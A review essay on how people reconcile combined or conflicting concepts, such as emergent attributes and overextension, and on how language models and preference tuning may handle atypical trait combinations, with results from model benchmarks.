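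In Thagard's account, people start with a network of associated concepts and decide which to accept and which to reject. A positive link between two concepts is satisfied if they accept both or reject both, and a negative link if they accept one and reject the other. Each link has a weight, and the best interpretation has the highest total weight of satisfied links.

In a small network with invented weights, "office career" has a positive link of 3 to "Harvard-educated" and a negative link of 4 to "carpenter", and "Harvard-educated" has a negative link of 3 to "carpenter". Someone who hears about a Harvard-educated carpenter has to accept both descriptions, which leaves the link between them unsatisfied. Accepting "office career" satisfies a weight of 3 and rejecting it satisfies 4, so the best interpretation rejects it and satisfies only 4 of the total weight of 10. If we replace "carpenter"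 with "lawyer" and make all three links positive, accepting everything satisfies all 10. Thagard conjectures that people turn to explanations and analogies when even the best interpretation fits badly.

The network can also produce emergent attributes without any explanation. In Thagard's example, some people's stereotype of Black people includes aggression. Adding "well-dressed" activates "businessman", which suppresses "aggressive", although neither original concept is directly linked to being unaggressive. An emergent attribute is therefore weak evidence that someone has reasoned about causes, and an explicit story about how the person became a carpenter is better evidence.

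Hutter and Wood tested whether people need effort to produce emergent attributes. They gave 82 students two minutes each to list the traits of a combination and of its two parts. Some students described a female bricklayer or a male nurse, and others described a male bricklayer or a female nurse. The students also rated how far they saw each person as an individual or as a member of a group.

| | Likely pairs | Unlikely pairs |
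|---|---|---|
| Surprise (1–7) | 2.49 | 4.20 |
| Emergent attributes per list | 0.82 | 1.48 |
| Attributes shared with the parts | 8.10 | 6.16 |
| Seen as individual (1) or group member (7) | 4.71 | 2.98 |

Even for the unlikely pairs, about four fifths of the attributes came from the parts. The difference in emergent attributes fell just short of statistical significance. The clearer result was that students who saw a female bricklayer or male nurse more as an individual listed more emergent attributes, but there was no such connection for the likely pairs. In a second experiment, an extra mental load weakened the connection, which supports the idea of an effortful second stage. In a third, stopping people from listing attributes did not change how far they saw the person as an individual, so the emergent attributes probably did not produce that view.

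The raw counts can include traits that aren't really emergent, because each student made only one list per label. Suppose a student has a 30% chance of writing "hard-working" for a bricklayer, for a woman and for a female bricklayer. About 15% of the time (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7), the word will appear only on the list for the female bricklayer and count as emergent, even though the student thinks all three are equally hard-working. The same error affects likely pairs, so the difference between the two kinds of pair is more informative than either count alone.

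In *Causal reasoning and social-category combination*, Quinn, Hutter and colleagues (2009) point out that most of the early evidence for causal reasoning relied on people's own reports of their thinking. They tested it indirectly, using the finding that people treat an attribute as more central to a concept if it explains other attributes. Participants judged how typical various individuals were of a combination. Emergent attributes were more central than attributes from either part, especially when the parts clashed. This supports Kunda's view of how people handle a clash, but it can't show whether they try averaging first.

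Groom and colleagues found a third method, which neither account emphasises. People who know only a few members of a combination seem to generalise from them, and develop a stereotype of the combination itself after they meet more. The researchers asked 54 students to rate either male or female elementary schoolteachers on five traits, and then to rate one they remembered. On a ten-point scale, ratings of the group and the remembered teacher differed by an average of 1.11 points for men and 1.82 for women. Of the students who rated men, 80% said they had thought of that teacher while rating the group, compared with 16% of those who rated women. From a later experiment, the researchers attributed the difference to how familiar the combinations were, and ruled out the incompatibility of their parts. So people may describe a rare combination differently from a common one even if its two traits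 are compatible.

In *Constructing complex social categories from distinct group membership information*, Xia, Solomon and colleagues compared trait ratings of 25 pairs of nationality and occupation, such as "Irish musician", with ratings of each part. The more familiar the pair, the more its ratings differed from those of its parts. This would make sense if people learn facts about actual Irish musicians. It is harder to explain if people depart from the parts mainly when a combination is strange. However, the result may not apply to pairs that clash, because being Irish doesn't conflict with being a musician.

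Xia and colleagues also found that the occupation, which came last in the phrase, shaped the ratings more than the nationality did. In Hampton's membership experiments, the later noun, the one after "which are", also had more weight. The grammar differs, though, because "musician" is the main noun in "Irish musician", whereas "games" only qualifies "sports" in "sports which are games".

### Whose description it is

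Descriptions also depend on the describer's point of view. Hampton, with Margaret Dillane and Laura Oren, asked people to describe a socialist, a stockbroker and a socialist stockbroker from the point of view of either a socialist or a stockbroker. Participants who took the socialist's view described a socialist stockbroker much like any other stockbroker, and the reverse was true for those who took the stockbroker's view. Across four such pairs, including an Oxford graduate and a factory worker, participants' descriptions of the combination kept only 11 of the 65 attributes (17%) that they gave to their adopted side alone, but 55 of the 80 (69%) that they gave to the other side alone.

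Most of the attributes that the combination inherited from the other side were unflattering. Of the 63 attributes that participants rejected for both parts, they accepted 22 (35%) for the combination. The strict count for objects was 8%, though the two studies used different scales. Some of these emergent attributes were explanations, such as a "possible mental breakdown" for the Oxford graduate in a factory. Others, such as "traitor" and "unconventional", were only comments on how odd the combination was. A count of emergent attributes should therefore separate explanations from such comments.

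A second experiment used pairs such as a car mechanic who reads romantic fiction, and told participants that the person was either a man or a woman. When participants imagined male points of view, the emergent attributes for men included 19 negative and 8 positive ones. When they imagined female points of view, the emergent attributes for women included 3 negative and 34 positive ones. These results may reflect what participants thought mechanics or romance readers would say. Even so, asking participants to speak as someone else was enough to change which half's attributes they kept when describing the combination.

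### Reconciling two discordant traits

Occupations and social groups imply many traits at once. A request for someone who is "A but also B" often names just two, as in "strict but kind". Solomon Asch and Henri Zukier studied such requests in *Thinking About Persons* (1984). They gave people pairs of discordant traits and asked them to describe someone who had both. Asch had already found in 1946 that people could imagine almost any two traits in one person. The 1984 study identified six ways in which they do this:

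| Strategy | Example | How the traits fit together |
|---|---|---|
| Segregation | Brilliant and foolish | Brilliant in intellectual matters, foolish in practical ones |
| Depth | Sociable and lonely | Sociable on the surface, lonely underneath |
| Cause and effect | Dependent and hostile | Hostile because they resent their dependence |
| Common source | Cheerful and gloomy | Both come from a moody temperament |
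| Means and end | Strict and kind | Strict for the other person's good |
| Interpolation | Intelligent and unambitious | Something else, such as an earlier disappointment, explains the gap |

All six keep both traits, but they differ in how much they add and how they change each trait. Interpolation adds a fact about the person's life, as in the earlier example of the liberal who favours military spending because of an army childhood. A column that argues for a larger army as a way to protect democracies abroad uses means and end instead, without an invented biography. Counting emergent attributes would detect interpolation but could miss means and end. Segregation specifies where each trait applies, though it can look like a text that only alternates between traits.

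Sarah Hampson's 1990 study of trait pairs found much less invention. Some groups suggested behaviours that were likely or unlikely for someone with each trait and with both, and other groups rated them. As Hampton describes the results, 31 of the 32 behaviours for compatible pairs, such as unsociable and unfriendly, followed the expected pattern of inheritance. For conflicting pairs, such as thorough and haphazard, the combination kept only 16 of the 25 behaviours that were likely for at least one trait. Neither kind of pair produced any emergent behaviours.

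Hampton suggests that people see traits as causes of behaviour. They invent traits to explain why a Harvard graduate works as a carpenter, but they seldom invent behaviour to explain why someone is both thorough and haphazard. The difference from Asch and Zukier's results may also come from the task. People writing a description can say that someone is strict in order to be kind, but a list of likely behaviours includes the strictness and the kindness without connecting them. The number of emergent attributes found in a study will therefore depend on whether participants list traits, list behaviours or describe the person.

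### What a comparable test of a model needs

A test of a language model needs the model's descriptions of A, of B and of both together, all generated under the same instructions. If the descriptions of A and B came from humans instead, a word that appears in nearly all of the model's descriptions, such as "resilient", would seem to have been added specifically for female bricklayers.

Likely pairs that share a part with the unlikely one, such as a male bricklayer for comparison with a female bricklayer, show how many attributes appear or disappear when the parts don't clash. A model can describe each label hundreds of times, which largely removes the error of single lists. Researchers can then ask the same model to rate every attribute for each part and for the combination, since leaving an attribute off a list doesn't mean rejecting it. They would also need to keep the point of view constant,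 count new attributes, and code each explanation by the strategy it uses.

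## What the training of language models predicts

A language model's habits come from its training, so we can predict from that training how the model will combine an atypical pair of traits before looking at any experiments, though some of these predictions conflict.

A perfect predictor of text would combine two traits well even if they rarely occur together. If a columnist sincerely opens with "As a liberal who wants a larger defence budget", the rest of the column will probably show both traits. Anticorrelation makes such columns rare, but it has little effect on what follows once the opening has named both traits.

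If a base model still fails, there must be another reason. The model may have seen too few of these columns and have to build one from what it knows about each trait. Or the opening may be misleading, for example if people who write "I'm a liberal, but" often go on to argue the conservative case.

A toy experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) supports the idea that a model infers what kind of person is writing. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 short articles from an invented encyclopedia. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed both sets. Of the articles the network generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. Only the third kind could write an article containing statements from both sets, so the network should continue such an article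 with a mix of both. However, the third kind wrote a third of the training articles, while liberal hawks write a much smaller share of real columns.

### Three rules for combining two traits

Suppose that every text shows only A, both traits, or only B. When a prompt names A alone, a model writes these three kinds with probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. When a prompt names B alone, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85. Three simple rules give very different predictions for a prompt that names both:

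| Rule | Only A | Both | Only B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Product | 32.7% | 34.6% | 32.7% |
| Literal conjunction | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The mixture rule takes a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities. It rests on the assumption that the model treats the prompt as ambiguous and writes each text as if the prompt had named only one trait. *PICLe* (2024) describes a language model's output as a weighted mixture of personas, with weights that depend on the prompt. Under this rule, "both" has a probability of 10% whatever the weights, because it has that probability under either trait.

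*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model whose predictions were a mixture of two tasks. The model was trained to copy one character from a string of eight, with the examples in the prompt showing which position to copy. In training, all the examples in a prompt used the same position. When half the examples instead copied the second character and half the sixth, the model gave each answer a probability of about 0.5. However, that prompt is ambiguous and no single character could fit both halves, whereas "A but also B" more clearly asks for both traits, and one text can have both.

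The product rule multiplies P(x given A) by P(x given B) and divides by P(x) for each kind of text x, then rescales the results to add up to 1. P(x) is how common that kind of text is overall, for which we can use the equal mixture here. "Only A" and "only B" each get 0.85 × 0.05 / 0.45 ≈ 0.094, while "both" gets 0.10 × 0.10 / 0.10 = 0.10, or about 35% of the total. *Controllable Image Generation with Composed Parallel Token Prediction* (2024) applies the rule to images and states the assumption that the conditions are independent of each other given the output. For text, this means that once we know the text, learning that it fits label A must tell us nothing more about whether it fits label B.

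The same work likens the product to an intersection, but in our example the product gives "both" much less often than an intersection would, because 5% of texts written for one trait show only the other. If we cut this error to 1% and raise the most likely kind of text to 89%, the product rule gives "both" 72% of the time, while the mixture still gives it 10% of the time. So if models combine traits by something like the product rule, those that follow single-trait prompts more reliably should also do better on atypical pairs, which could be tested. A shortfall alone, such as the one Liu and colleagues measured for incongruous personas, isn't enough to distinguish the two rules.

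Literal conjunction discards every text that lacks either trait. It works only if the model treats both traits as requirements and can write a text that meets them. Research on generators that combine attributes such as topic and sentiment gives reason to doubt the second condition. *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2022) warns that its method may not find a reliable intersection when the training texts for different attributes diverge too much. *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation* (2024) describes a related problem that arises when one pair of attributes occurs together far more often than the alternatives in the training data. If nearly all sports articles were positive, for example, a generator might learn to treat a positive tone as part of writing about sport.

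### Why preference tuning could make the combination rarer

The people who rate answers for preference tuning may favour typical ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this "typicality bias" and base it on psychological findings, such as that people like what is familiar and find easily read text more truthful. They write the reward that an answer earns as:

reward = true quality + α × log(base probability)

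Here the base probability is how likely the base model was to write the answer, and α is the strength of the bias. (A noise term that depends only on the prompt cancels out.) Tuning maximises this reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best possible tuned model then follows:

tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

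Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so among answers of equal quality, tuning makes the likely ones more likely. If α equals β, tuning squares the base probabilities, and the mixture's 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 become 0.2025, 0.01 and 0.2025. These sum to 0.415, so the share of "both" falls from 10% to 0.01/0.415, or about 2.4%.

This prediction depends heavily on the base model. If the base model already follows the product rule, "both" is slightly the most likely kind of text, and squaring raises its share from 35% to 36%. The calculation also treats each kind as a single text, whereas the formula applies to individual texts. If the model could write 45 different columns with only A, 10 with both and 45 with only B, each with a probability of 1%, squaring would leave the shares unchanged. The share of "both" shrinks only if individual columns with both traits are less likely per word than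 columns with one. That seems plausible for combinations that few people write about, but it is an extra assumption.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a set of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same prompt and estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's chance of being judged more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in typicality was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. We can't use these estimates of α directly in the formula for γ, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

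In four more datasets, the preferred answer was the more likely one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This evidence is weaker because the comparisons didn't hold quality constant, and the ratings in one dataset came from GPT-4 rather than people. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models, which stand in for human raters during training. The reward models' scores correlated only weakly, at about 0.1 on average, with how much more likely a text was under one language model than under others. But this measure removes whatever the language models have in common, so it doesn't test whether reward models score typical text higher in general.

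Typicality bias can't explain all the loss of variety, because much of it happens before preference tuning. In Zhang and colleagues' test with poems, a diversity score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracked two versions of the open model Olmo 3. The version that imitated reasoning by two other models lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and 4% in preference tuning. The version with broader training data lost 38% and 23% at the same stages. So a model may lose unusual combinations because the example answers it was trained on contained few of them, regardless of what raters preferred.

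*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training objective could also narrow the output without any bias in the ratings. Two answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities as in the base model, so "only A" would stay 4.5 times as likely as "both" in the mixture. A difference in rewards changes this ratio exponentially. With the paper's example of a low penalty, β = 0.001, a reward advantage of only 0.01 multiplies an answer's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

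Fine-tuning can correct narrow output, though. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two answers to the same question matched. On survey questions, three of four models had typical match rates 1.6 to 2.9 times those of human respondents, but on programming tasks some models varied more than people did. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought both the overly uniform and the overly varied models close to the human level. If this carries over, a model trained on many columns by actual liberal hawks should reproduce their range.

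Zhang and colleagues also offer a remedy that needs no training: asking the model for several answers along with their probabilities. On the poems, this preserved about 67% of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% for an ordinary request. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did about as well as simply asking for all the answers at once, or worse. Either request could help show whether the problem with atypical pairs comes from tuning or from the base model. Asking for many columns should bring some of the atypical ones back if the base model could write them and tuning has hidden them, but should make little difference if the base model never learned to write them.

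### Why preference tuning could also help

Tuning sharpens the base probabilities most simply when answers are equally good. But a user who asks for a liberal hawk and gets an ordinary liberal has not got what they asked for, and raters should mark the answer down. Let Δ be the extra reward for an answer that shows both traits. In the mixture, "only A" starts out 4.5 times as likely as "both", and tuning multiplies the odds of "both" against "only A" by:

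exp((Δ − α ln 4.5) / β)

Since ln 4.5 is about 1.5, tuning makes "both" more common if Δ is more than 1.5α and less common if Δ is less than that. The penalty β affects the size of the change but not its direction. If α equals β, an extra reward of 1.5β keeps "both" at its original 10%, and an extra reward of 3.7β raises it to half of all answers.

The disagreement is therefore about how much raters penalise an answer that fulfils only half of a request. HelpSteer doesn't show this, because the main comparison used only pairs with equal correctness. If raters overextend, as Hampton's participants did, they may accept a very liberal column with one friendly line about the army, and Δ will be small. Human judgements of combined categories would then shape the model through its training, even if the model combines concepts in some other way.

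Tuning can also damage a model's ability to follow explicit instructions. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models to favour one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism. At first the models could adopt either side on request, but with more training they increasingly gave the favoured answer even when told to take the other side. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which of two answers matched the requested side. Further training on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability.

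This is a reason for caution about literal conjunction, which requires a model to recognise both traits. But the training didn't reward the model for following instructions to take the other side, so it resembles the case where Δ is zero. Developers of commercial models train for many goals at once, including obedience, and Dierking and colleagues don't present their experiment as a model of that process. They also asked for only one side at a time, so the experiment didn't test combinations.

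A direct test would be to give one model the same atypical pairs before and after preference tuning. If its outputs show both traits less often after tuning, typicality bias or another narrowing effect has outweighed the reward for obedience, and if they show both more often, the reward had the larger effect. Olmo 3's developers have released versions of the model from every training stage, so researchers could run this test without training their own.

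### Four predictions about human-like combination

The human experiments suggest four more predictions. Each could fail, and each could also come true merely because the model has copied patterns in its data:

| Human effect | Prediction for a model | Data frequencies could explain it if | It would suggest a human-like process if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overextension | The model accepts a text as "A and B" that it rejects as B | This happens only with familiar cases, such as chess, that people already describe this way | This happens with new texts, and more often when they show more of A |
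| Emergent attributes | The model adds attributes that it gives to neither part | Real texts about the combination contain the same attributes | The attributes explain the conflict, and appear less often for equally rare pairs that don't conflict |
| Dominance | One trait shapes the output more than the other | The trait with more training text has more influence | The trait with more important attributes has more influence, even when both are equally common in the data |
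| Typicality | Some examples fit the combination better than either part | Ratings follow how often texts link the example to the combination | Ratings follow the fit of attributes, even for invented examples |

For overextension, even the result in the last column would show only that models resemble people, not that they share a mechanism. *Emerging Dimension Weights in a Conceptual Spaces Model of Concept Combination* (Lewis and Lawry, 2016) treats membership of a combination as a weighted sum of membership in its parts. With equal weights, an opinion column that scores 1.0 as liberal and 0.3 as pro-military would score 0.65 for the combination. Any system that averages scores this way will overextend, whether or not it represents concepts as people do.

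Emergent attributes allow a sharper test. Under the mixture rule, an attribute can't be more common in texts for the combination than in texts for the part where it is more common. The product rule can amplify an attribute that the parts share. If an attribute appears in 30% of texts for A, 30% for B and 10% of all texts, the rule predicts it in 62% of texts for the combination. But if an army childhood appears in 1% of texts for liberals, 1% for hawks and 1% of all texts, the rule predicts it in only 1% of texts for liberal hawks. A jump to 30% would contradict both rules, but researchers would have to check whether real liberal hawks mention such childhoods that often before concluding that the model had invented an explanation.

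Dominance is harder to interpret. When people combine two categories, the smaller one often dominates. A mixture weighted by frequency would favour the more common trait, but the product rule also favours the rarer one. If nearly every text fits A, then P(x given A) is almost the same as P(x), so the two cancel out and B determines the result. A stronger influence from the rarer trait is therefore not enough to suggest a human-like process.

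Dominance can also have causes other than the traits' frequency. Xiong and colleagues gave larger models equal numbers of examples of each task, but GPT-3.5 strongly preferred naming a country's capital to naming its continent or capitalising its name. In Lewis and Lawry's simulations of agents that learn to communicate, the labels' weights depended on which objects the agents met. When objects were more often borderline for the first label than for the second, the first label's weight settled at 0.25. A fair test for dominance would therefore match the traits for clarity as well as frequency, and swap their order in the prompt.

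Preference tuning also complicates the study of typicality, because it could concentrate a model's output on the most common example even if the model does not distinguish better examples from worse ones. Pairs of traits whose most common example is not the best one would help separate frequency from typicality. For instance, televisions are the common example of furniture that is also a household appliance, but people rate them as mediocre examples. If a model writes about televisions and also rates them as excellent examples, it is probably following frequency. If it writes about them but rates them as mediocre, that would fit a judgement based on attributes, though the model could also have learned the ratings from text.

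## What models say when asked about combined concepts

In most studies of how language models combine concepts, researchers ask the model for a judgement, such as what is true of a "peeled apple" or which of two descriptions is more probable. The model doesn't have to adopt either concept as a trait. Researchers have tested emergent attributes most thoroughly in this way, and overextension only indirectly.

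### Empty stores and banana tables

Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, tested GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on Murphy's phrases from 1988. Earlier tests had mostly measured whether a model rates two phrases as similar, which it can often get right by comparing the separate words. Comparing the words doesn't work for emergent attributes, because neither word has them.

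Murphy had paired 18 adjective-noun phrases with attributes that he expected to emerge from the combination. For 15 of them, people rated the attribute as more typical of the phrase than of either part. GPT-2 couldn't answer questions about typicality, so Lake and Murphy compared the probabilities it assigned to the same ending after different phrases. For example, they compared the probability of "lose money" after "Empty stores" with its probability after "Stores", "Regular stores", "Crowded stores" and "Empty things". Because the ending stayed the same within each item, its length and rarity couldn't affect the ranking. An item counted as correct if the ending was most probable after the original phrase.

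GPT-2 got 7 of the 15 five-option items right, where random guessing would average three. Two of the seven, "Russian novels are written in Russian" and "green bicycles are painted green", may have been easy because they repeat a word. GPT-2 also ranked new saws as rustier than ancient ones and clean bowls as stickier than dirty ones. Adding a sentence of context did not change the score.

GPT-3 did much better with pairs of nouns. People interpret new compounds fairly predictably, usually taking the first noun to describe how an artefact is made or used, as in "stew skillet", or to give an essential property of a natural kind, such as where it grows, as in "swamp squash". Li, Carlson and Potts (2022), in *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds*, asked GPT-3 to explain 38 such compounds and sorted its 456 explanations by type. With the best prompt, the mix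 of types correlated with the human mix at 0.93. Results were similar for another set of compounds that shared no words with the first, so GPT-3 probably hadn't just memorised the published answers.

GPT-3 could still have relied on information about each word, without any general concept of artefacts and natural kinds. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced the words with nonsense words. One prompt defined a "gmtomflxri" as a tropical yellow fruit and a "putrlv" as a piece of furniture, then asked what a "gmtomflxri putrlv" is. The correlation fell to 0.105. The researchers also had to discard many more explanations, about 30% of which reversed the nouns, describing a banana table as a kind of banana.

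Newer models handle invented words better. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models up to GPT-5.4, found that they can work out a nonsense word's meaning from context and reinterpret it as people do when the sentence requires an unusual reading. Like people, they also avoid putting adjectives such as "asleep" before a noun, but they failed to do this with invented adjectives of the same type. The study didn't include noun compounds, so it doesn't directly test whether the GPT-3 result holds for newer models.

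### Is a peeled apple still red?

*Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest test of emergent attributes, a dataset of 12,315 combinations of a phrase, an attribute and a type. Of the attributes, 8,201 come from one of the parts, 2,501 are emergent and 1,613 are cancelled. The phrases come from comparisons in books, news and websites, such as an economy "as unstable as an apple on a toothpick". GPT-4o mini proposed the attributes and their initial types, and paid annotators chose the final types. Annotators often disagreed about emergent attributes. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and about 0.5 in a later check of the finished data.

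The two words in these unusual phrases appear together about half as often as they would by chance, on a geometric average that excludes phrases that never occur in Google's collection of books. The words in ordinary two-word concepts appear together about 55 times as often as they would by chance. The words in the unusual phrases are therefore mildly anticorrelated in text, but the concepts needn't conflict. Being an apple doesn't count against being on a toothpick the way being a liberal counts against wanting a larger army.

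Song and colleagues set three tasks:

- Given a phrase, name an emergent or a cancelled attribute.
- Given a noun and an attribute, add a modifier that makes the attribute emerge. For "apple" and "rare", "blue apple" is a good answer.
- Given a phrase and an attribute, identify the attribute's type.

For the first two tasks, GPT-4o rated how strongly the attribute applied to the phrase and to each part. The emergence score is the rating for the phrase minus the higher of the two ratings for the parts, or zero if that is negative. If "unstable" gets 0.9 for an apple on a toothpick, 0.1 for an apple and 0.3 for a toothpick, the score is 0.6. The cancellation score reverses the subtraction. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.85. The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100, for ordinary prompts:

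| | Naming emergent attributes | Naming cancelled attributes | Finding a phrase for an emergent attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.6 | 50.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.2 | 52.7 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 55.5 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.6 | 59.8 | 24.2 |
| o1-mini | 42.1 | 61.3 | 24.5 |
| o1 | 43.5 | 68.4 | 32.6 |
| Students | 49.2 | 58.6 | 38.0 |
| Answers in the dataset | 58.4 | 69.5 | 59.9 |

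Three of the models beat the students at naming cancelled attributes, but none beat them at naming emergent ones. The attributes GPT-4o gave as emergent fitted the phrase almost as well as the students' did (83.3 against 85.0), but they also fitted one of its parts better (44.1 against 37.7). For example, "delicious" describes an apple on a toothpick, but it describes any apple equally well. So the models tended to name inherited attributes when asked for emergent ones.

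The comparison with people is rough because only five students took part, and their scores use the best answers when several took the same test. When Song and colleagues also used the best of five answers from each model, GPT-4o scored 57.8 for emergent attributes and o1 scored 60.9, both above the students. Choosing the best answers with the same judge that scores them inflates the result, but it still suggests that models can find emergent attributes and often don't give them in their first answer. All six models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. From GPT-4o to o1, the cancellation score rose by 13 points and the emergence score by only 3.

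GPT-4o also had trouble identifying types of attribute. It was right 56.4% of the time across four types, and 57.5% of the time when unrelated attributes were excluded, compared with 81% for people. It recognised 90% of emergent attributes, but it also called 60% of the inherited ones emergent. If asked to count the emergent attributes in a description of a liberal hawk, such a model would therefore probably count too many. Rating the attribute separately for each part of the combination, as Song and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

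They also tried to improve the answers with a method based on spreading activation, a psychological theory in which thinking of one concept brings related ones to mind. The model lists concepts related to each word, discards those irrelevant to the original pair, and repeats this up to five times before it answers. With links from ConceptNet, a public database of concepts, GPT-4o's scores rose from 40.8 to 45.8 for emergent attributes, from 55.5 to 63.3 for cancelled ones, and from 20.4 to 26.9 for phrases. Without the discarding step, the score for cancelled attributes was 55.6, so nearly all of that gain came from removing irrelevant concepts. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step helped less. Qwen's best score for phrases with the method was 24.2, slightly below its 24.5 without it.

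Models did much better than people on a test with different scoring. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* counts a blend only if both concepts shape the same property. On blending, 35 models averaged 43.4% and 75 people averaged 12.8%. The people lost most of their points because they often failed to find a valid connection. Models therefore look better on tests that reward a sound connection between two concepts than on tests that reward an attribute neither concept has.

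### Overextension and typicality

We searched preprints and found no study that tests a language model with Hampton's membership questions, so we don't know whether a model would classify chess as a "sport which is a game" after answering that it is not a sport.

The closest research is about whether something still belongs to a category after an adjective modifies it. Combining two concepts doesn't always mean taking their overlap, since a fake crowd may not be a crowd. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) describes human ratings of 798 adjective-noun pairs on a five-point scale. People disagreed widely about "fake crowd", and even an adjective that doesn't usually affect category membership can put it in doubt, as in "homemade cat". Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, found that models can extend these judgements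 to new pairs but don't reproduce the full spread of human answers.

That difference would matter in a repeat of Hampton's experiments, because overextension is most common for borderline items, which people disagree about. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found a similar weakness in everyday inferences, such as how likely it is that traffic was worse than usual. Models mostly agreed with people about very likely or very unlikely conclusions but much less about uncertain ones, and their repeated answers almost never varied as much as people's. If a model gives the same answer to a borderline question every time, its share of yes answers will be 0% or 100%, and researchers can't compare it with the shares in Hampton's tables. They would need to ask for ratings or read the probabilities directly.

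Typicality tests have mostly used single categories. The three classic sets of human ratings in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) contain 1,049 items, such as robins as birds and squash as fruit. These ratings can show whether a model treats a robin as a typical bird, but not whether it treats a guppy as a typical pet fish.

*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) comes closer, because its Italian items include combinations such as "bicchiere di vetro" (glass tumbler) and "bicchiere da shot" (shot glass). It tested whether models picked the item that people think of more readily as the more typical of two. They did so less often in categories where people had named many examples, and more often when the two items differed greatly in how readily people named them. But this measure of typicality is close to frequency, so the test can't separate typicality from frequency, which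 a test of human-like combination would need to do. It also compares items within the larger category, not within the combination.

### Linda the bank teller

Researchers have much more often tested the conjunction fallacy, which is judging "A and B" more probable than A. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cares about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The mistake resembles overextension, because Linda's close fit with feminists makes up for her poor fit with bank tellers.

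The problem is so famous that a model has probably seen it and its correct answer many times. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested both the original and an adapted version on Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original and wrongly in all 500 responses to the adaptation, with an average confidence of about 95% in the wrong answers. Changing the order of the options did not change its choices.

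Five hundred responses to one question show that a model answers it consistently, but not how it answers others, so Imperatrice and colleagues collected another 15,000 responses to 30 conjunction problems. Jev broke the conjunction rule in 54% of them, and its accuracy varied greatly with the wording and the order of the answers. Its correct answer to the original question was therefore a poor guide to how it handles conjunctions. Jev is built for fast decisions, so a chatbot that reasons before answering may do better.

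Earlier chatbots also reacted to superficial details of the problem. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) gave models a worked example before each of 500 problems and changed the name in the example from Linda to Bob. This changed whether GPT-4 Turbo answered correctly in 123 cases, 110 of them in the direction that a bias toward "Linda" predicts. GPT-4o showed no significant effect when it answered directly (14 changes in that direction and 18 in the other), but did when asked to think step by step (64 and 22).

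Familiarity with a famous puzzle can also hinder a model on an easier version. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) added to the description of Linda a sentence saying she is active in the feminist movement, then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or active in the movement. Although the added sentence gives the answer, the paper presents o1's solution as an example of "reasoning delirium", in which material from the famous puzzle corrupts the reasoning about the simple one.

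A language model may answer a question about Linda correctly because it remembers the answer, or incorrectly because it confuses the question with the original problem. New problems avoid both difficulties, but even then the conjunction fallacy would reveal little about how the model combines concepts. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) proves that no Bayesian model can produce the fallacy. Both classical and quantum models can if making one decision affects the next, and the usual data do little to narrow down which model is right.

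### Can a tiger snort?

Aerts, whose quantum models fit Hampton's ratings, has also tested chatbots for what physicists would call non-classical behaviour. In *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (2025), Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Gemini for good examples of "The Animal Acts", where "acts" means making a sound. Each question combined one pair of animals (horse and bear, or tiger and cat) with one pair of sounds (growls and whinnies, or snorts and meows). For horse and bear with growls and whinnies, the choices were "The Horse Growls", "The Horse Whinnies", "The Bear Growls" and "The Bear Whinnies".

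The first option in each pair counts as +1 and the second as −1, and an answer's score is the animal's number multiplied by the sound's. For example, "The Horse Whinnies" scores −1 and "The Bear Whinnies" scores +1. The test, known as the CHSH inequality, adds the average scores for three of the four questions and subtracts the average for the one that combines horse or bear with growls or whinnies.

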